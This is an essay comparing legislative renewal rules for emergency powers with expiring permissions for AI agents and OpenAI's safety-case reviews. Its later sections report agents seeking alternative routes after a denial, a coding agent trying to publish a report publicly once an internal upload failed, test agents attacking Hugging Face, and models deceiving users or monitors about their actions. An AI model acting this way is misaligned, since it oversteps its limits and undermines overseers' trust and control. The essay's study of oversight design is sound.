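With an 80 percent requirement, 21 members out of 100 can end a power that the other 79 think necessary. The 21 may be wrong about the danger, or may use their votes to demand something unrelated. A government that needed the votes of four fifths of the chamber would face many more demands like the one that put a digital currency ban into the 2026 surveillance bill.

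Ackerman answers that the minority is meant to have this power. A president who knows he will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use his powers carefully from the start and to share information. Ordinary criminal and security law would still apply after the emergency ended, and another major attack would allow a new declaration. A minority that blocked an extension would also risk being blamed if an attack followed. The French votes support this last point. After the Nice attack, the Assembly voted 489 to 26 for an extension, and the votes in favor equaled 85 percent of all its seats.

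Most bills in the US Senate need 60 votes to end debate. Supporters of plain renewals of surveillance powers fell short of 60 in 2005 and 2015, and each time Congress later passed a version with tighter limits. But the requirement also applied to bills that would change those powers, and in 2010 it blocked new privacy protections. A higher threshold for renewal is therefore more useful if a simple majority can still amend the terms.

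Ackerman's replies are persuasive for an emergency that follows a single attack, but less so for a pandemic or a war, where the danger may grow over many months without any one event that would justify starting again.

Leaders may also avoid the rule altogether. During the COVID-19 pandemic, South Africa's government declared a state of disaster under an ordinary statute instead of using section 37. The Minerva Center's *Emergency Laws and Regulations in South Africa* (2016) notes that such a declaration lapses after three months unless extended, and the minister could extend it a month at a time without a vote in the Assembly. The state of disaster lasted from March 2020 to April 2022. An opposition party went to court, and in *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs* the Supreme Court of Appeal had to consider whether the state of disaster was in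 effect a state of emergency.

A state of disaster is milder than a declaration under section 37 because it does not let the government suspend constitutional rights, and the government may have had good reasons to choose it. But the country's strictest renewal rule had no effect on more than two years of exceptional restrictions, because it applied only to section 37 declarations, which ministers did not need.

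Ackerman responds to this kind of avoidance by arguing that leaders without a workable emergency law will claim something worse. A follow-up essay, *This Is Not a War*, rejects the idea that a campaign against terrorism gives a president wartime powers, which have no natural end. An emergency law with firm limits would at least remove the excuse that the law offers no way to respond. This is a reasonable argument for having such a law, but a president who dislikes the limits could still claim war powers, and judges would have to be willing to stop him.

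The rule also has to be harder to change than to satisfy. A future majority in Congress could repeal an 80 percent requirement written into a statute or a chamber's own rules. South Africa avoids this problem because amending its bill of rights takes two thirds of the Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces. A government with the votes to remove the 60 percent rule would already have enough to meet it.

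### An independent report before the vote

Higher thresholds do not help legislators who lack the facts. The ARTICLE ONE Act would require a written report with every declaration and renewal, covering the reasons for the emergency, its likely length, its cost and what the government had done in the past year. The report would contain far more than a continuation notice does, but the president would write it. POGO wants Congress's audit office to study the emergency statutes. That study would be independent, but it would not assess each renewal.

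The stricter design requires someone outside the government to read the secret material and publish a report before the legislature votes. Australia has done this for some powers. In 2003 its parliament let the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, detain people for up to seven days to question them about terrorism. When parliament later moved the expiry date to September 2018, it also required a review by the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, a lawyer with access to classified information.

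The monitor, Roger Gyles, recommended in 2016 that parliament abolish the detention power, which ASIO had never used. A parliamentary committee agreed in 2018. Parliament nevertheless extended the deadline more than once while the government prepared a replacement, and abolished the power only in December 2020. The law that abolished it also widened ASIO's questioning powers to cover spying and foreign interference, and lowered the minimum age for questioning from 16 to 14.

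The review seems to have made a difference, since an unused power is easy to renew and no scandal had forced a change. It took four years, however, and the government got something in exchange. Reports can also have no effect, as when British ministers rejected Lord Colville's advice to drop exclusion orders. Terms of reference can also limit what a review questions, as when Lord Jellicoe's required him to accept the need for anti-terrorism laws.

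The holder of a power may be able to disable the body that reviews it. In September 2023, three months before Section 702 was due to expire, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended renewing it and requiring court approval for searches about Americans. In January 2025, President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without the quorum it needs to act as a board.

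A legislature could provide that the power expires if no report appears, which would give the government a strong reason to keep the reviewer in place. But opponents could then end the power by blocking the reviewer's appointment. Ackerman suggested instead that opposition parties hold a majority on the committee that oversees the emergency. Its members would be hard to remove and eager to find fault, but the public might discount their findings as partisan.

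### A separate vote that members can amend

A good report has limited use if leaders put the renewal into a spending bill the following week. An approval resolution under the ARTICLE ONE Act could contain only the approval of one declaration or order and a list of powers. The same rule for Section 702 would have ruled out the 2026 plan to renew it through the defence bill.

Lawmakers who can amend a renewal bill can improve oversight, but they can also prolong or widen the emergency powers. In France, each extension of the state of emergency needed its own act of parliament. In November 2015 deputies amended the first extension to require the government to inform parliament promptly of the measures it took, and the law committee's later monitoring depended on that duty. In July 2016, after the attack in Nice, the government asked for three more months and parliament gave it six. In Washington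 in 2024, House members similarly added both reporting duties and a wider definition of the companies that must assist surveillance.

The American bills would prevent that kind of expansion, because Congress could restore only the powers in the president's original request. It also could not attach conditions such as a warrant requirement or a shorter term, the changes that mattered most in disputes over surveillance. Under a bill that the South African government published in 1997, the Assembly could instead reject a single emergency regulation, or one provision of it, and leave the rest of the emergency in place.

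A rule requiring separate votes can't fully bind a later legislature. The ARTICLE ONE Act says that a future law overrides its provisions only if that law says so explicitly, but one sentence in a defence bill would satisfy that condition. The requirement would still make an attempted override easier to notice, and members would have to defend it.

Separate votes also make accidental lapses more likely. Congress has often used spending and defence bills to extend surveillance powers for a few months when it could not agree on terms, as it did in November 2019 and December 2023. A total ban on such extensions would remove this way of preventing a lapse. Allowing one extension of perhaps 60 days in a must-pass bill, but requiring a separate bill for any longer renewal, would give negotiators time without letting them avoid the vote.

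## Expiring authority for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by operating software, for example to read email, run commands or make payments. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gave it permission. Several papers from 2026 propose that this permission end on a set date unless a person renews it. Without an end date, the agent may keep acting after its principal has changed jobs, finished the project or forgotten about the agent.

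*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this problem as "authorization decay". A permission that was right when granted becomes stale or excessive because the task is complete, the instructions have changed or the material has become more sensitive. An action that was acceptable at the first step of a task may be wrong at the fiftieth, after the agent has delegated work to other agents several times.

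Suppose an office manager lets an agent read the firm's mailbox and pay suppliers until 31 March. The agent holds the power, and the payments stop on that date unless the manager renews it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls this kind of grant temporal delegation, meaning authority that is valid only within stated times. Full delegation, at the other extreme, lets the agent act for the person without any constraints.

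### Who renews the permission

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) deals with agents that run on a schedule while nobody is present. The owner signs a standing delegation that identifies the agent, limits what it may do and how often it runs, and sets a firm end date. The surrounding software uses this document to issue a short-lived permission for each task, and the agent cannot act on the document directly. The office manager would not have to approve every week's payments, but would have to sign again after 31 March.

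*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which every permission has an end date and long-lasting authority requires repeated renewals, each of which leaves a record. An agent that hands work to a second agent can give it a shorter term than its own but never a longer one.

This rule stops an agent from extending its authority through a helper, but it doesn't specify who renews the first permission in the chain. The proposal gives that job to a "controller", which could itself be a program. If the program renews the permission whenever the agent is still running, the agent in effect renews its own permission. As with a US president's yearly continuation notices, there would be a record of every renewal, but nobody independent could refuse one. Requiring the owner's signature avoids this, as long as the agent can't use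 the owner's account to sign.

### What happens if nobody acts

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an agent's permission lapses at the end of its term, and the owner can revoke it sooner if the agent misbehaves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes the further condition that an agent keeps its access only while it meets certain measures of trust. This resembles a conditional sunset and depends just as heavily on who does the measuring.

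Stopping an agent partway through a task can be disruptive, which creates pressure to renew its permission. *Authorization Architectures* points out that a permission may expire in the middle of a task, so that the user has to grant it again without revisiting what it was for. If the agent has moved only half of the firm's records to a new system when its permission expires on 31 March, the manager can hardly refuse to renew it. An owner can reduce this pressure by choosing an end date that falls between tasks.

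### Work that continues after expiry

Ending an agent's permission may not end the work it has started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervising agent that launches several others and is then shut down, leaving them running with nobody in charge. It recommends passing the shutdown signal down the chain and checking, before every sensitive action, that the authority behind it is still valid. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses agents that act inside people's online accounts, argues that revoking a permission should also stop pending automated actions.

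Some work should continue after an agent's authority expires, however. If the office agent ordered goods in March and the supplier has shipped them, the supplier should still be paid in April. A savings clause for agents could follow the bankruptcy statute of 1800 and let them finish open cases without starting new ones. The clause that covered Section 702 in 2026 was much broader, and an equally broad one for agents would give the expiry date little effect.

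An agent may also reach a forbidden result by another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for alternative paths after a user denies a request. Some participants had seen agents do more than asked while staying inside the permitted workspace. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a case from its own offices in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked it. Presidents similarly used another law to keep export controls in force. A refusal is therefore safer if it rules out the result as well as the method.

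### How users respond to permission requests

Evidence on whether people would take such renewals seriously comes mostly from coding agents, which write and run software. Many of these agents ask the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for a piece of work.

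As with parliamentary renewals, a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment to test whether people would refuse a request that they should always refuse. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

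The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who had already answered 50 requests may also have been hastier from the start. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even so, human review would have to be several times better in real work to be a dependable safeguard.

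Many users avoid the decision. In the same article, Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Sixty-two percent of users had either used that mode or told the tool not to ask again about a type of command. Telling the tool not to ask again makes a temporary permission permanent, as Congress did with much of the Patriot Act.

Automatic approval also becomes more common with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the share of sessions that ran without any manual approval among people who had signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. The share was about 20 percent among new users, according to The Decoder, and more than 40 percent among people with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. At the time, users had to turn on automatic approval themselves.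 In August 2026 Anthropic made its automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, although The Decoder describes the difference as small. These users seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and objecting, much as the British Parliament does under its negative procedure. This can work well while somebody is watching, but it gives no protection when the principal has left or lost interest, which is the situation expiry dates are meant for.

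Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than growing trust.

The requests also give users little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most of them show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with how agents handle files, and counts user review as a factor in 105. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these. In 31, some of them among the 80, the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Because the sample consists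 of problem reports, it can show how approval fails but not how often.

All these figures concern single actions or plans, whereas a renewal decides whether the agent keeps its authority at all. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people think harder about larger, less frequent decisions, but some of those rejections probably meant only that the user wanted a different plan. Comparable figures for renewals do not seem to exist yet.

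### An illustration: one hour a week for renewals

Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. Suppose a user spends one of those hours deciding which agents should keep their permissions, and gives each decision equal time. With *a* agents, *p* permissions per agent and *r* renewals of each permission per week, each decision gets 60/(*a* × *p* × *r*) minutes.

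| Agents | Permissions per agent | Renewals of each per week | Decisions per week | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 minutes |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 12 minutes |
| 5 | 1 | 5 (every working day) | 25 | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| 5 | 4 | 5 (every working day) | 100 | 36 seconds |
| 5 | 4 | 20 (every hour of use) | 400 | 9 seconds |

If it takes ten minutes to check what an agent has done and whether its task still matters, a user with an hour a week can properly review only six of 400 renewals due. Shorter terms leave less time for authority to become outdated, but they also require more frequent renewals, leaving less attention for each one. *Authorization Architectures* warns that asking too often leads people to grant broad permissions just to stop the requests.

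The user need not divide the hour equally. Someone who could tell which six renewals mattered could spend ten minutes on each. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) supports this with a simulation of ten-task sessions in which each request made the next approval more likely. Fewer requests helped only if the remaining ones were the ones that mattered. The ranking of policies changed with the assumed strength of fatigue, so the simulation cannot show how many requests are too many.

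Another way to save time is to renew all of an agent's permissions together. As with the Coronavirus Act, though, a manager who wanted the agent to keep reading email but stop making payments would have to renew both permissions or neither.

### How an owner differs from a legislature

Rome depended on its dictators to resign, but software can enforce an end date without the holder's cooperation. For example, a bank's payment system can reject an office agent's requests from 1 April.

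Refusing to renew is also much easier, because the manager needs no majority in two chambers and faces no veto. If the permissions are separate, the manager can renew one and drop the other within a minute. With only one person deciding, a permission can't lapse the way powers did in March 2020, when the two chambers of Congress disagreed on a text.

Enforcement works only in systems that check the permission and that the agent cannot bypass. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone, meaning confining a model to a sealed-off computer environment. An agent that pays invoices is unlikely to attempt anything similar. But an owner cannot assume that an expiry date will stop the most capable agents, whose authority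 it matters most to end.

When one person decides whether to renew an agent's authority, there is also no opposition to challenge the decision. British governments nearly always had the votes to renew their anti-terrorism powers, but other MPs had a reason to look for faults and a chance to describe them in public. The office manager benefits from the agent's work and may be the only person who considers the renewal. A firm could correct this by giving the decision to someone who does not depend on the agent's output.

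The renewer's dependence on the agent for information is harder to fix. Legislators also relied on the agencies whose powers they were renewing, though courts, inspectors and leaks sometimes provided information the agencies had not. A user may have only the agent's account. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research in which developers found unfamiliar code written by agents hard to review and sometimes treated passing tests as evidence that the code was correct.

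The agent's account can also be false. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the newspaper that the model showed more deception than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had done. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* repeats a claim by unnamed sources that some unreleased models had satisfied human monitors with misleading explanations. In such cases, a renewal based on the agent's own account would be worth little.

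An independent record of what the agent did would help the renewer. OpenAI recommends keeping tamper-proof transcripts of what agents do during training, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The renewer would then know far more than most members of Congress knew about the phone records programme, but would need time to read the record. A second AI system could read some of it, since Anthropic's experiment suggests that software can be better than tired people at spotting dangerous commands. But only somebody who knows the firm's plans can say whether it still wants the agent to pay its suppliers.

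### Whether OpenAI's safety cases are an approval rule

OpenAI proposed a form of renewal for its own work on 28 September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Safety cases, which are also used in aviation and nuclear power, are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. The company that trains the model holds the power here, rather than the model.

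*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article for a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. The training team writes a safety case before it starts or continues a run. Another team member then writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

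This works much like an approval rule. Those who want to continue have to make the case, and the reviewers receive a critical report as well as a favourable one. Requiring every reviewer to agree is stricter than the 80 percent majority that Ackerman proposed for long emergencies. If a priority safety alert goes unanswered for too long, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI already had a similar rule in August for staff, who were expected to pause an activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

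But no one outside OpenAI has to agree. An approval rule takes the decision away from whoever holds the power, whereas OpenAI's reviewers all work for the company that wants the model. Internal oversight bodies can see the safety case, and auditors are to have enough access to check it, but neither group has the executives' veto. Mowshowitz would extend the veto to board members and technical staff so that one level of management does not hold it alone.

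The guidelines as Bu describes them also set no expiry date for approvals. A run is supposed to pause if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines its safety case. If nobody finds one, the run can apparently continue on its original approval. Such a rule is weak because the people who must notice the problem often want to continue.

In September OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it said it had introduced them and that a model needed a safety review to advance to the next stage, for example from research to use by employees. The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. Together, the two documents describe internal approval at set stages, which is stronger than a continuation notice but weaker than an approval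 rule.

OpenAI has shown that it can deny itself permission to proceed. It paused training in August and again in September, and it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions required real sacrifices, and they are better evidence than a written procedure. But OpenAI made them before it introduced safety cases, so they do not show how the new procedure works. The company could also decide on its own when to resume.

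A proposal from early December would apply the same idea to the whole industry. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says they did not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

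The decision would come due when a model reached a capability threshold rather than on a fixed date. That suits a technology whose progress is hard to predict, and it would spare reviewers from renewing approvals when nothing has changed. But a threshold, unlike a date, requires someone to measure the model's capability. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some kinds of improvement. OpenAI calculates its published scores with its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Unless that changes, the company that needs the approval would also determine when it was due.
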